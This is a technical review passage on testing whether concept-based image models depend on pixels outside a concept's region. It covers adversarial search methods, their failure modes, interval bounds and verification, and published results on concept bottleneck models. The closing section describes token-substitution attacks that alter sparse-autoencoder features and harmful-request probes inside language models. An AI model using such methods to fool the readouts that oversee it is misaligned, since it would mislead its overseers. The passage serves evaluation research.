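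Most networks don't receive pixel values between 0 and 1, because developers usually subtract an average and divide by a measure of spread first. The limit has to use the same scale. If the average is 0.5 and the spread is 0.25, black becomes −2 and white becomes 2, so the search should clip to that range. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 would rule out everything darker than mid-grey and much of what is brighter. Image files also usually store only 256 levels for each colour, so the tester should round the final x′ to those levels and run the model again to confirm that the effect remains.

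An image can have valid pixel values and still look unnatural. If the 10,000 features from earlier, with weights of 0.001 or −0.001, all start at mid-grey (0.5) in an image with a logit of 3, the search can lower the logit by 5 by turning each feature fully black or fully white. The probability then falls from 0.953 to 0.119, a leakage of 0.83, although no single feature has a noticeable influence. The altered surroundings would look like television static. Limiting pixels to their valid range solved the problem in the four-feature example mainly because there were so few features to change.

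Limits on individual pixels also cannot express every rule a tester might want. For the concept "there is a bowl", the tester may need to forbid drawing a second bowl elsewhere, but each pixel of that bowl would still be within its limits. The tester has to inspect the altered images for such cases, or permit only changes too small to draw a bowl.

### A limit on the size of the change

A stricter rule keeps each feature within a distance κ of its original value. Heo and colleagues write the altered input as x + ε ⊙ m, where the mask m marks the irrelevant features and ε holds the proposed change to each feature, at most κ in size. Multiplying by m cancels any change to relevant features, so the search needs no separate step to restore them. They designed this method for training rather than testing. Their masks mark features that a person has identified as misleading, such as a coloured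 patch that appears in photographs of harmless skin blemishes but not in those of cancers.

Their search also has a different objective, which is to maximise the model's error on the true label, so it searches in only one direction. If a concept is present and the model gives it a probability of 0.95, the search tries to lower that probability, which can fall by up to 0.95. But if the model wrongly gives the concept a probability of 0.05, the search can lower it by no more than 0.05, while an upward search might raise it by up to 0.95. A test of leakage needs both directions because it concerns what the score depends on, not whether the score is right.

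The choice of κ changes what the test can detect. With a small κ, high leakage means that changes people would barely see can alter the concept's score. But a small κ also rules out many of the changes that motivated the test, such as repainting a white belly black, so a predictor that reads the tail's colour from the belly might pass.

A larger κ only adds permitted changes, so the true leakage cannot fall as κ grows. Running the search at several values of κ and plotting the results is therefore informative. For the 10,000 weak features that start at mid-grey, leakage rises from 0.07 at κ = 0.1 to 0.83 at κ = 0.5. A predictor that depended on one outside feature with a large weight could have the same leakage at κ = 0.5, so the tester should also look at where the changes occur in the image.

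If the range is bounded, a search is sometimes unnecessary. Heo and colleagues describe interval bound propagation, which passes the lowest and highest value of each feature through the network, layer by layer, to get limits that the output cannot exceed. In the worked example, letting x₃ and x₄ range from 0 to 1 gives a logit between 2.2 and 3. These limits are exact for a single linear layer. With more layers they tend to grow too wide, because the method treats each unit's range as independent of the others, so Heo and colleagues recommend it only for networks with fewer than four layers. That would cover the three-layer predictors that Raman and colleagues tested, but not the seven-layer ones with the highest leakage. For larger networks, Heo and colleagues use projected gradient search, which they note is not guaranteed to find the worst change.

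### A penalty for large changes

A fourth option permits any change but subtracts a penalty that grows with its size. The search then maximises:

|g(x′)_j − g(x)_j| − λ × ‖x′ − x‖

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the altered and original images, and λ sets how much each unit of distance costs. At λ = 0 this is the published formula. After the search, the tester drops the penalty and reports only the change in probability.

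Raman and colleagues used such a penalty to check whether high leakage depended on extreme changes. They tested only one network design, a seven-layer concept predictor, on one set of simple drawings, the images with two objects. Larger penalties reduced the leakage, but it remained high on some images that the search had distorted only slightly. This is important evidence for their argument because the unlimited search can give almost any predictor a high score.

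The 2024 and 2025 versions of the paper describe the penalty differently. In the 2025 version, it measures distance from the original input, as in the expression above. In the 2024 version, it keeps everything outside the region close to white, the background colour in these drawings, so that the altered images resemble the training data.

The two penalties favour different images. Suppose the concept concerns the shape on the left, and there is a triangle on the right. Penalising distance from the original favours keeping the triangle, while penalising distance from white favours erasing it, so even the unaltered image is penalised. But every training image has a shape in that position, so erasing the triangle would make the image off-distribution. The version based on the original input is the better check on whether a small change is enough.

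Choosing λ is awkward in either case. In the worked example with no range limit, a penalty of λ = 0.05 makes the best x′ about 9 units away from x, with a leakage of 0.86. At λ = 0.2 the penalty outweighs the gain from any change, so the best x′ is x itself and the leakage is 0, even though the predictor is the same. Even at λ = 0.05, a search that starts at x would stop immediately, because the first small move adds a penalty of 0.05 per unit of distance and changes the probability by only about 0.026 per unit. Squaring the distance prevents this immediate stop, since the penalty for very small moves is then almost zero. A limit of κ is easier to interpret than a value of λ, because κ is the most that each pixel may change.

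### Settings the papers leave out

Raman and colleagues report using gradient ascent, but they do not state the number of steps, the step size, or whether they clipped the values to a range. The formula suggests that they did not clip. If so, the number and size of the steps determine how far the search goes, because a search over unlimited values has no natural stopping point.

In the worked example, with steps of 0.1 and no range limit, leakage is 0.05 after 10 steps and 0.946 after 100. Leakage also depends on the type of step. Some searches add η times the gradient instead of its sign, so features with small weights move more slowly. After 100 such steps on the logit with η = 0.1, x₃ is 5 and x₄ is 3, which gives a logit of −0.4, a probability of 0.401 and leakage of 0.55.

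A search of fixed length complicates comparisons between models because it moves the score further in a network whose logit changes steeply than in one whose logit changes gently, even if both would eventually reach the same maximum. This effect could explain some of the difference in leakage between the three-layer and seven-layer predictors. Publishing the step rule, the number of steps and the permitted range would let others check, as would a plot of leakage against distance from the original image for each network.

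## Checking that the search has found the worst change

The search always produces an altered image that anyone can run through the model to check the result. If the "white tail" probability falls from 0.95 to 0.40 on that image while every tail pixel keeps its value, the leakage for that concept is at least 0.55. This is a lower bound on the true maximum, because some other image that the search never reached might lower the probability further.

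Checking the search matters much more for low results than for high ones. A better search could not have raised the leakage of 1 that Raman and colleagues measured in their seven-layer predictors. A result near 0 can mean that the model hardly depends on the outside pixels, or that the search failed. In the journal version of their paper, small fully connected networks with three layers of five units had an average leakage of 0.49, plus or minus 0.40. Some of these networks may have depended less on the outside pixels, or the search may have got stuck on them. The paper describes no repeated starts or convergence checks that could show which explanation is right.

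### How a search gets stuck

A predictor with three features is enough to show the problem. Only x₁ belongs to the concept's region, and the logit is:

z = 4 × relu(x₁) − 2 × relu(x₂ − x₃) − 1

The function relu replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers as they are. Units that apply it, called ReLU units, are very common in image networks. Each of the three features can range from 0 to 1. The original input is x = (1, 0, 0), so z = 4 − 0 − 1 = 3 and the probability is 0.953.

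At this input x₂ − x₃ is exactly 0, where relu has a corner and common software sets its slope to zero. The gradient of z is therefore (4, 0, 0). The search sets the entry for x₁ to zero, which makes every entry zero, so the input doesn't change in 100 steps and the search returns a leakage of 0. But setting x₂ to 1 gives z = 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 and a probability of 0.731, so the true leakage is 0.953 − 0.731, or about 0.22.

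The problem can also occur away from the corner. If x₃ started at 0.5, the second ReLU unit would be inactive, meaning its input is negative and its output stays at zero under any small change. Large networks have so many units that the whole gradient is rarely zero, but it still leaves out every unit that is inactive at the current image. Suppose one unit responds to white bellies and raises the "white tail" logit. On a photograph of a brown-bellied bird, that unit is inactive, so the gradient doesn't show that painting the belly white would raise the logit.

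A search that maximises the probability instead of the logit can also stall at the flat ends of the sigmoid function. If its steps use only the gradient's sign, the search keeps moving until the computer rounds the slope to zero. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, that happens at a logit of about 17, where the computed probability is exactly 1.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked an image classifier that its developers had presented as resistant to adversarial examples. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much more effective without changing any of the classifier's decisions. Maximising the logit would not help with the three-feature predictor, however, because its logit is also flat at the starting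 point.

A search can also run out of steps before it reaches the worst case. Suppose a search on the three-feature predictor starts at x₂ = 0.6 and x₃ = 0.5, where the second ReLU unit is active. After 100 steps of 0.001, x₂ is 0.7 and x₃ is 0.4, which gives a leakage of only 0.04. With steps of 0.01, the search reaches the true worst case after 50 steps. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) point to two published evaluations of defences that used only 7 and 10 steps. They also found that the standard attack in the four most-used Python libraries returned the last image it reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Saving the best image found so far prevents this error.

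### Improving the search

The simplest remedy for a flat starting point is to start the search from a different point. If the search draws x₂ and x₃ at random between 0 and 1, x₂ is larger than x₃ half the time. The second unit is then active, and the search reaches the true worst case. The other half of the starts get stuck and return 0. With ten random starts, the chance that all fail is about 1 in 1,000. The starting points should spread over the whole permitted range, because a very small random change may leave most inactive units inactive.

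Running the search from more starting points can help more than running it for more steps. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a classifier's accuracy under attack fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack used 100 steps from a single start. With 100 steps and 1,000 random starts, accuracy was 52.9%. That last figure was measured on a subset of 1,000 images, so a little of the difference may be due to chance.

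Plotting the best score so far against the number of steps, with one line for each start, helps diagnose problems with the search. If the lines are still rising at the end, the search needs more steps or larger ones. Pintor's team automated this check by flagging any search whose last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement. If the lines level off at very different heights, the search needs more starts.

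If searches from different random starts all level off at the same value, it is more believable, but not certain, that they have found the worst change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* describes the most thorough experiment of this kind, with 100,000 random starts for each of five images. The final values for each image were close together, without outliers, although the altered images were far apart. The paper acknowledges that isolated higher values could still exist. Its searches allowed only small changes to each pixel, so the same pattern may not hold when everything outside a concept's region can take any value.

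Croce and Hein also found that an attack with a fixed step size tended to level off below the best value they could find, even after 1,000 steps. They tried seven step sizes. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps. At set points, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the score or if the best score has stopped improving, then continues from the best image so far. The tester chooses only the total number of steps.

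### Comparing with methods that need no gradient

The tester can check the search independently by pasting the concept's region into other photographs from the dataset. For "white tail", the tester keeps the original tail pixels, takes all the other pixels from a second photograph, and runs the model on the result. If the rule on permitted changes allows any valid pixel value, the search could have found any of these composites. If one of them moves the score more than the search did, the search has failed to find the worst change.

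In the three-feature example, suppose another input has x₂ = 0.8 and x₃ = 0.1. Copying these values into the original gives z = 4 − 1.4 − 1 = 1.6, a probability of 0.832 and a change of 0.12. This is well below the true worst change of 0.22, but it shows that the search's answer of 0 was wrong. The search can then restart from the best composite. Swaps also take little compute, since a hundred of them need only a hundred forward passes, and the same composites can be reused for every concept that shares the region.

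Random changes provide a similar check, although they usually have weak effects. The tester can also run the search on a predictor with a known answer, such as the three-feature one, to check the code for errors.

### Lessons from adversarial attacks

Failed searches are a long-standing problem in research on adversarial examples, because a defence can appear strong just by making gradients useless to the search. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. With better attacks, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

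They list five warning signs of a misleading gradient:

- A single large step does better than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it.
- Random sampling finds damaging changes that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase success.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.

The first three apply directly to a locality test, but the last two need more care. An attacker who can change the whole image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so if the attack fails, it must be faulty. In a locality test the region stays fixed, so a leakage of 0 is correct under any limit if the predictor depends only on the region. An unlimited search is still a useful check, although its score is a poor measure of leakage. For the three-feature predictor, the unlimited search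 returns a leakage of 0 from the original starting point, but setting x₂ to 10 lowers the probability to almost zero, which shows that the search failed.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise to the network. They argue that these five signs don't cover every case, so their absence doesn't prove that the gradients are sound.

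Ordinary design choices can hide a concept predictor's gradients, even though its developers have no reason to hide them. Some models round each concept to yes or no, which gives a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the search should use the logit before rounding. If the software rounds pixel values before they reach the network, the tester can use a technique from Athalye and colleagues that runs the rounding step as usual but treats it as leaving the values unchanged when computing the gradient. If a model draws random samples, as a probabilistic CBM may do, the search should average the gradient over several samples, since it may otherwise follow the noise.

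AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four attacks that need no tuning, is now the usual tool for testing classifiers' robustness. Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD with different objectives. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

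*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describe AutoAttack as the standard, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it. However, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that results are particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which ranks implementations of gradient attacks by how well they find a model's true worst case.

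AutoAttack needs adapting to measure locality leakage, because it can alter the whole image and counts wrong decisions rather than measuring how far a score has moved. A tester could add the mask for the concept's region, run Auto-PGD on the concept's logit in both directions, and restrict Square Attack to patches outside the region. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends two checks that would suit this combination. Doubling the number of steps should not increase success, and the gradient-free attack should do worse than the gradient attacks.

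### An upper bound from intervals

All of these methods raise the lower bound. Showing that leakage is low requires an upper bound, a number that no permitted change can exceed. Interval bound propagation, the layer-by-layer calculation of limits mentioned earlier, can provide one. For the three-feature predictor, it runs as follows:

1. The region is fixed, so x₁ is 1. Both x₂ and x₃ lie between 0 and 1.
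2. The difference x₂ − x₃ is lowest at 0 − 1 = −1 and highest at 1 − 0 = 1.
3. Applying relu turns the interval from −1 to 1 into the interval from 0 to 1.
4. Multiplying by −2 gives an interval from −2 to 0.
5. The term 4 × relu(x₁) is exactly 4, so z lies between 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 + 0 − 1 = 3.
6. The sigmoid function turns these limits into probabilities of 0.731 and 0.953.

The original probability is 0.953, so no permitted change can move it by more than 0.22. The search with random starts found an input that moves it by exactly 0.22, so this is the exact leakage. The calculation of the upper limit used no gradient or starting point, so the flat spot that trapped the search did not affect it.

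The bounds often don't meet when several units depend on the same feature. Suppose a network computes relu(x₂) in two units and then subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but each unit's interval runs from 0 to 1, so the method allows any difference from −1 to 1. If this difference replaced x₂ − x₃ in the predictor above, the upper bound would still be 0.22, although the true leakage would be 0.

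Such errors grow with depth. Suppose each unit adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If every input has an interval of width 1, the sum has an interval of width 10. Even if relu then cuts that width in half, the intervals become five times wider with each layer, reaching a width of 125 after three layers and 78,125 after seven. A logit interval that wide allows almost any probability between 0 and 1, so it provides no useful information about the model.

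### Proofs and sufficient reasons

More precise methods divide the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU unit is active or inactive. Within each case, the logit is a weighted sum. In the three-feature example, if x₂ is at least x₃, then z = 3 − 2(x₂ − x₃), which is never below 1. If x₂ is smaller, z is 3, so the lowest possible logit is 1. But the number of cases can double with every unit whose state is uncertain, so thirty such units can produce about a billion cases.

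Verification tools avoid examining most of these cases by first computing bounds and splitting only where the bounds are too loose. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, won the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It can prove properties of some image networks with millions of weights, but typically when each pixel may change by only a few of its 256 brightness levels. With such small changes, most ReLU units stay in the same state. A locality test that lets every pixel outside the tail range from black to white leaves the states of far more units uncertain, so a tool that succeeds on the usual problems may not be able to handle this one. The small predictors for squares and triangles, or a strict limit on the size of the change, are better places to start.

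Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, describe adversarial search as the half of verification that disproves claims. A search can disprove a property by finding one counterexample, but establishing the property requires a verifier to prove that it holds for every permitted input. Their position paper proposes applying such searches to rules about concepts, such as the rule that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign. Locality can also be written as a rule, which requires the "white tail" probability to stay within 0.1 of its original value for every image with the same tail pixels.

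A closely related idea from research on formal explanation is the sufficient reason, a set of features that fixes a model's decision whatever values the remaining features take. If no feature can be removed from the set without losing this guarantee, the set is also called an abductive explanation. The guarantee is much stronger than what Shitole and colleagues required of their image patches, since they only blanked out or blurred the rest of the picture.

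In the three-feature example, x₁ = 1 is a sufficient reason for predicting that the concept is present, because the probability never falls below 0.731. It is also minimal, because letting x₁ fall to 0 can lower the logit to −3, which reverses the prediction. The leakage is still 0.22, so features outside a region can move the score even when the region fixes the yes-or-no decision. When the probability is close to 0.5, a small leakage can change the decision. For example, a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 changes it with a leakage of only 0.04.

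Finding an abductive explanation from scratch takes a lot of computation. One common procedure starts with all the features fixed and tries to release them one at a time, with a new proof at each step, so a 224 by 224 image would need 50,176 proofs, one for each pixel. A locality test needs only one proof per concept and image, because the tester has already chosen the region and only has to establish whether it is a sufficient reason.

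No proof of this kind is necessary if the concept predictor receives only the pixels in the region, because its leakage is 0 by construction. This guarantee fails if another network first uses the whole image to locate the tail. Changing the background could then move the crop and alter the score, so the tester has to run the search on the two networks together.

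## What the search has found in trained models

Raman and colleagues ran the search on convolutional networks, which process an image in small overlapping patches, trained to predict concepts. The networks classified every shape correctly in the drawings of squares and triangles, but changes outside a concept's region still moved its probability by at least 0.4 on average in every network design, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers.

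### Squares and triangles

The drawings had one, two, four or eight independent shapes with concepts attached, and the networks had three to seven layers. Each score is based on only 15 pairs of network and input, from three trained networks per design and five inputs for each network. In an example from the 2023 version of the paper, Raman and colleagues changed only the right side of a drawing, and the network's prediction for the shape on the left changed from a triangle to a square.

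Leakage is an average change in probability, so it doesn't count flipped predictions, but it does set a minimum for how many flipped. A probability that stays on the same side of 0.5 can move by at most 0.5, while one that crosses can move by at most 1. If a share s of the probabilities cross, the leakage L is therefore at most s + 0.5 × (1 − s), which gives:

s ≥ 2L − 1

At a leakage of 0.9, at least 80% of the probabilities must have crossed 0.5. At 0.4, the formula gives no minimum. If the original probabilities were all close to 0 or 1, anywhere from none to 80% could have crossed. The results for seven layers are therefore much stronger evidence of changed predictions than the results at the bottom of the range.

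### Depth and the number of shapes

Leakage rose with the number of layers, but the deeper networks were also wider, with up to 512 channels in a layer compared with 64 in the shallowest. To separate depth from size, Raman and colleagues built networks that all had about 2.68 million parameters. The three-layer version had layers of 64, 64 and 32 channels, and the seven-layer version narrowed gradually from 64 channels to 20. Leakage still rose with depth and reached 1.0 at seven layers.

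Depth also enlarges the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one unit in the last convolutional layer. A unit with a small receptive field over a bird's tail cannot respond to the head. When the team held the receptive field's size constant, leakage again rose with depth, from under 0.8 at six layers to 1.0 at seven. This control is limited because a network's final layers normally combine units from all over the image, so pixels outside the concept's region can affect its score even when each unit's receptive field is small.

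Leakage rose with the number of shapes mainly in shallow networks, those with three or four layers. With eight shapes, it was high at every depth. Raman and colleagues suggest that more shapes mean more variation outside each region, which a network may memorise. Some of the rise may occur simply because the search can alter more of the picture. If every shape has an equal part of the picture, the search can alter half of the pixels when there are two shapes and seven-eighths when there are eight.

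Nobody has established why depth increases leakage. Raman and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models pick up more spurious correlations, but they designed the drawings so that one shape carries no information about another. They find the leakage surprising because the networks gain no advantage in training from using pixels outside the region.

However, training also does little to make the networks ignore them. Four shapes allow only 16 combinations, so training covers only squares and triangles as neighbouring shapes, not the many other patterns that the search can put there. Many functions fit the training drawings perfectly, and most of them may respond to those patterns. A deeper network's output may also change more steeply with its input, which would raise its score in a search of fixed length.

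### Fully connected networks

The team also tested small fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The two versions of the paper report different results for the same nine network sizes. Each result is an average over three networks, followed by the standard deviation.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Leakage, 2023 version | Leakage, 2025 version |
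|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.67 ± 0.32 | 0.63 ± 0.32 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.78 ± 0.32 | 0.80 ± 0.28 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.90 ± 0.14 | 0.97 ± 0.05 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.64 ± 0.26 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.61 ± 0.29 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.64 ± 0.26 | 0.57 ± 0.32 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.61 ± 0.07 | 0.49 ± 0.40 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.41 ± 0.07 | 0.74 ± 0.19 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.97 ± 0.04 | 0.74 ± 0.09 |

In networks with one hidden layer, leakage rises with width in both versions. Adding layers doesn't raise it. With 15 units per layer, the 2025 figure falls from 0.97 for one layer to 0.57 for two. Convolutional networks show the opposite pattern, so leakage does not always increase with depth.

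Scores vary too much between networks to support finer comparisons. An average of 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.40 could come from three networks with scores of 0.09, 0.49 and 0.89. Networks with three layers of ten units averaged 0.41 in one version and 0.74 in the other, a bigger gap than a reader would expect from either standard deviation. Three networks per design are enough to show that leakage is common, but not to rank designs whose scores differ by 0.2.

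Raman and colleagues offer one clue about the effect of width. For networks with a single hidden layer, they generated the image that most strongly activates each hidden unit. Some images resembled the shapes in the drawings, and others looked like noise. The proportion of units with noise-like images stayed about the same as the layer grew, so wider networks had more of them. Each such unit gives the search another way to affect the score from outside the region.

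### Noise, training time and separate training

Leakage persisted after most of the changes the team made to the data and training. After they added random noise to the drawings, seven-layer networks still had higher leakage than three-layer ones, although the number of shapes no longer made a significant difference. The 2023 version reports that changing the optimiser, or the relative weights of the concept and label errors, didn't remove the leakage either.

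Overtraining is another possible cause, since a network that trains for too long can memorise irrelevant details. The team checked this with a seven-layer network on the one-object drawings. More passes through the data raised both accuracy and leakage, and the network never had high accuracy and low leakage at the same time. Leakage fell slightly at 50 passes, the longest training they report, but the fall was not statistically significant.

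Leakage remained at 1 after independent training, so the label is not a necessary cause. This score is a poor test of whether independent training helps a little, because joint training also gave the maximum score, and two networks with that score can require changes of different sizes. The search with a penalty on large changes could have measured that difference, but the paper reports no such comparison. In most of the networks tested, regularisation, pruning and adversarial training either left leakage high or reduced accuracy.

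### Newer bottleneck designs

Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with two vectors, and probabilistic CBMs, which represent each concept as a distribution, also had high leakage. Leakage was lower in the probabilistic models, and in both designs it stayed about the same for drawings with one, two and four objects.

The difference between the two does not show that probabilistic concepts are better, because it could also come from the underlying networks. The embedding models used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, while the probabilistic ones used the 18-layer ResNet-18. A fair comparison would use the same network for both designs and a plain CBM.

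These results also complicate the finding about depth. Raman and colleagues describe both designs as comparable to a plain four-layer CBM, yet both use networks far deeper than the seven-layer ones that scored 1.0. ResNets have shortcuts that carry a signal past some layers, and they differ from the team's own networks in other ways, so the number of layers cannot be the only thing that matters.

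Locality leakage may also understate the problem in concept embedding models. It measures the change in a concept's probability, but the label predictor in these models receives a blend of vectors. A change outside the concept's region could alter the vectors and the predicted label while leaving the probability almost the same.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists concept embedding models as robust to perturbations and probabilistic CBMs as not robust. The leakage scores for these two model types are in the opposite order. The survey's category covers changes to the input or concept scores in general, and a model can resist small changes to the whole image but still be sensitive to large changes outside a region.

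### Attacks on the whole image

In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) searched for small changes anywhere in an image that would alter a CBM's predicted concepts but not its label. On a knee X-ray, for example, such a change could make the model predict bone spurs without changing its grade for arthritis severity. A doctor who trusted the explanation might treat a problem the patient doesn't have.

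With the symbols used so far, their search looks for the change δ that solves:

max G(g(x), g(x + δ)), where ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε, the label for x + δ is the label for x, and every pixel of x + δ is between 0 and 1

G measures how much the list of concepts has changed, and ‖δ‖_∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The formula does not include a region. Unlike locality leakage, it limits the size of the change and keeps the label fixed.

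The team defined G in three ways. An erasure attack lowers the score of a concept the model predicts is present until the score falls below a threshold, usually 0.5. An introduction attack raises the scores of absent concepts above the threshold. A confounding attack does both at once. Each search takes small steps along the sign of a gradient, as in the search for locality leakage, and stops when the label changes, the perturbation reaches its size limit or the steps run out.

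The team attacked 500 test images from each of three datasets: CUB, the knee X-rays, and a set of handwritten digits with 12 concepts, ten for the digit itself and two for whether it contains straight or curved lines. They left out images that the model had labelled wrongly or whose concepts it had predicted poorly. The X-ray concepts are graded, so the team counted a concept as erased if its value changed by more than 2.

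| Model and attack | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, erasure attack | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential training, erasure attack | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Joint training, ordinary adversarial attack | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The percentages are the shares of targeted concepts that the attack erased. The last row is for an attack whose objective included only the label, and it shows that concepts rarely disappear unless the attacker targets them.

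Adding concepts to bird photographs was harder than removing them. On jointly trained models, the introduction attack added new concepts equal to 33% of the original number, and 92% of the original concepts remained. On digits, it added 114%, but a digit has only two or three concepts to begin with, so a few additions produce a large percentage.

For the confounding attack, the team compared the lists of concepts from before and after the attack, dividing the number of concepts on both lists by the number on at least one. For birds, this overlap was 0.20 with joint training.

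Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, which they attribute to correlations between the concepts and the label. The erasure results support this, most clearly on digits, but the other results are less consistent. The introduction attack on birds added 33% with joint training and 30% with sequential training, a difference well within the reported spread. On X-rays, the sequential model was more fragile than the joint one, with the confounding attack changing concept values by an average of 1.06 and 0.57 respectively.

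The size of the changes is also unclear. The limit on the change, ε, was 0.2 for birds, 30 for digits and 10 for X-rays, and the last two make no sense for pixel values between 0 and 1. If the limit for birds is on that scale, it equals 51 of a pixel's 256 brightness levels, which people would often notice. Doubling it to 0.4 raised erasure's success rate from 65% to 99%. But the paper also gives a step size of 0.0001 and at most 1,000 steps for erasure. Those settings could move a pixel by only 0.1, so the published settings can't all apply to these results as written.

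Even if this kind of attack always succeeds, it provides little evidence about locality. A model that predicts "white tail" from the tail alone has a locality leakage of 0, but small changes to the tail's pixels might still erase the concept. The attack changes the tail, the head and the background together, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered. For the bird concepts that have a region, repeating the attack with the pixels in the concept's region fixed and comparing the two success rates would test this directly. The digits don't allow this test, since "this is a 4" depends on the whole image.

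The attacks do add evidence from real photographs and medical scans, on which Raman and colleagues chose not to run their search. Limiting the pixel changes, keeping pixel values in a valid range and holding the label fixed would also suit a locality test on such images.

### More recent attacks on bottleneck models

Later studies disagree about whether a concept bottleneck makes a model more or less robust. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, trace much of the disagreement to what researchers measure. Rasheed and colleagues (2024) measured labels and found that concept bottleneck models kept them correct under weak and moderate attacks more often than ordinary networks did, whereas Sinha's team measured the concepts. Both findings can be true of the same model, because Sinha's attacks are designed to change the concepts without changing the label.

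Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a CBM built on the same type of network, using images from an image generator. Before generating each image, they either slightly changed the generator's random input or switched some of its concepts on or off. On birds, the CBM's label changed more often than the ordinary classifier's at every strength tested. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the difference with five switched concepts remained statistically significant. On RIVAL-10, a dataset of ten everyday categories such as animals and vehicles, both models' labels almost never changed.

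A change of label in this experiment may be correct, because the generator had 15 bird concepts and a picture with five of them reversed may show what a person would call a different species. The experiment therefore compares how sensitive the two models are but doesn't show how sensitive they should be. RIVAL-10 would be a good dataset for a locality test because it includes outlines of the areas that show each attribute.

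Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, attacks the list of concept scores directly. When the label predictor is linear, a formula gives the smallest change to the scores that makes one species overtake another. If w_y and w_t are the weights for the current and the target species, and β is the current species' lead, the change is:

δ = β × (w_t − w_y) / ‖w_t − w_y‖²

plus a tiny amount to break the tie. On a model trained on 15 bird species, the average length of the change needed was 0.46. A Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the concept scores can change as the pixels do, then gives a minimum size for the corresponding change to the image. It does not give the image itself, or show which pixels an attacker would alter.

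Sridhar also reports that a new training penalty raised the required length from 0.46 to over 4,200 with little loss of accuracy. The higher figure can't be the true minimum. The model has 312 concept scores between 0 and 1, so no two lists of scores can be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the model still assigns different species to different photographs, replacing one photograph's scores with those of a photograph assigned to another species changes the label, and the length of that change is at most about 17.7.

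*Birds look like cars* (2025) examines a different kind of manipulation, which changes what a model's concepts stand for. It studies prototype networks, which explain a prediction by comparing the image with learned examples. The paper argues that CBMs cannot be fooled in this way because they are trained with a human label for every concept. That protection applies to the original CBM design, and the paper suggests that versions with concept embeddings or automatically generated concepts may be more vulnerable. Human labels don't prevent the input attacks described above, which leave the trained model unchanged.

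### Concept readouts in language models

Researchers also read concepts from a language model's internal activations, often with a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites the activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. People then name the features based on the texts that activate them. Like a "white tail" score, a named feature may or may not respond to what its name describes.

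Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models by replacing a single token, which is a word or part of a word. Text has no small steps like those between pixel values, so their search uses gradients only to make a shortlist:

1. Choose a position in the text.
2. Use the gradient to shortlist 300 tokens that seem likely to change the features in the desired direction.
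3. Try a sample of them in the model and keep the one with the largest effect.
4. Repeat for 10 to 30 rounds.

The team did this for every position, also tried adding one token at the end, and averaged the results over all these attempts. In the main experiment, on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, changing a single token left only 20 to 30% of the most active features the same as for the original text. The team also picked five features per text and tried to switch each one on or off. They succeeded for over 60% of these features overall, and for about 90% when switching them off. They consistently failed to switch on the features that had been least active, many of which probably never respond to any text.

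A new token can change what a text means, and the features should then change too. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect one broad concept, such as whether a request is harmful, from the language model's own activations. The probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often on the altered texts than on the originals, and usually less than 3 points more. The language model therefore still represented the broad concept when the autoencoder's features changed. Many features stand for narrower concepts, and the probes did not test whether the model still represented those.

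Replacing a word with a synonym had a milder effect. About 66 to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, and none of the individually chosen features switched on or off. Most of the damage to single features therefore came from searching for a bad token, much as gradient steps change an image score more than random changes do.

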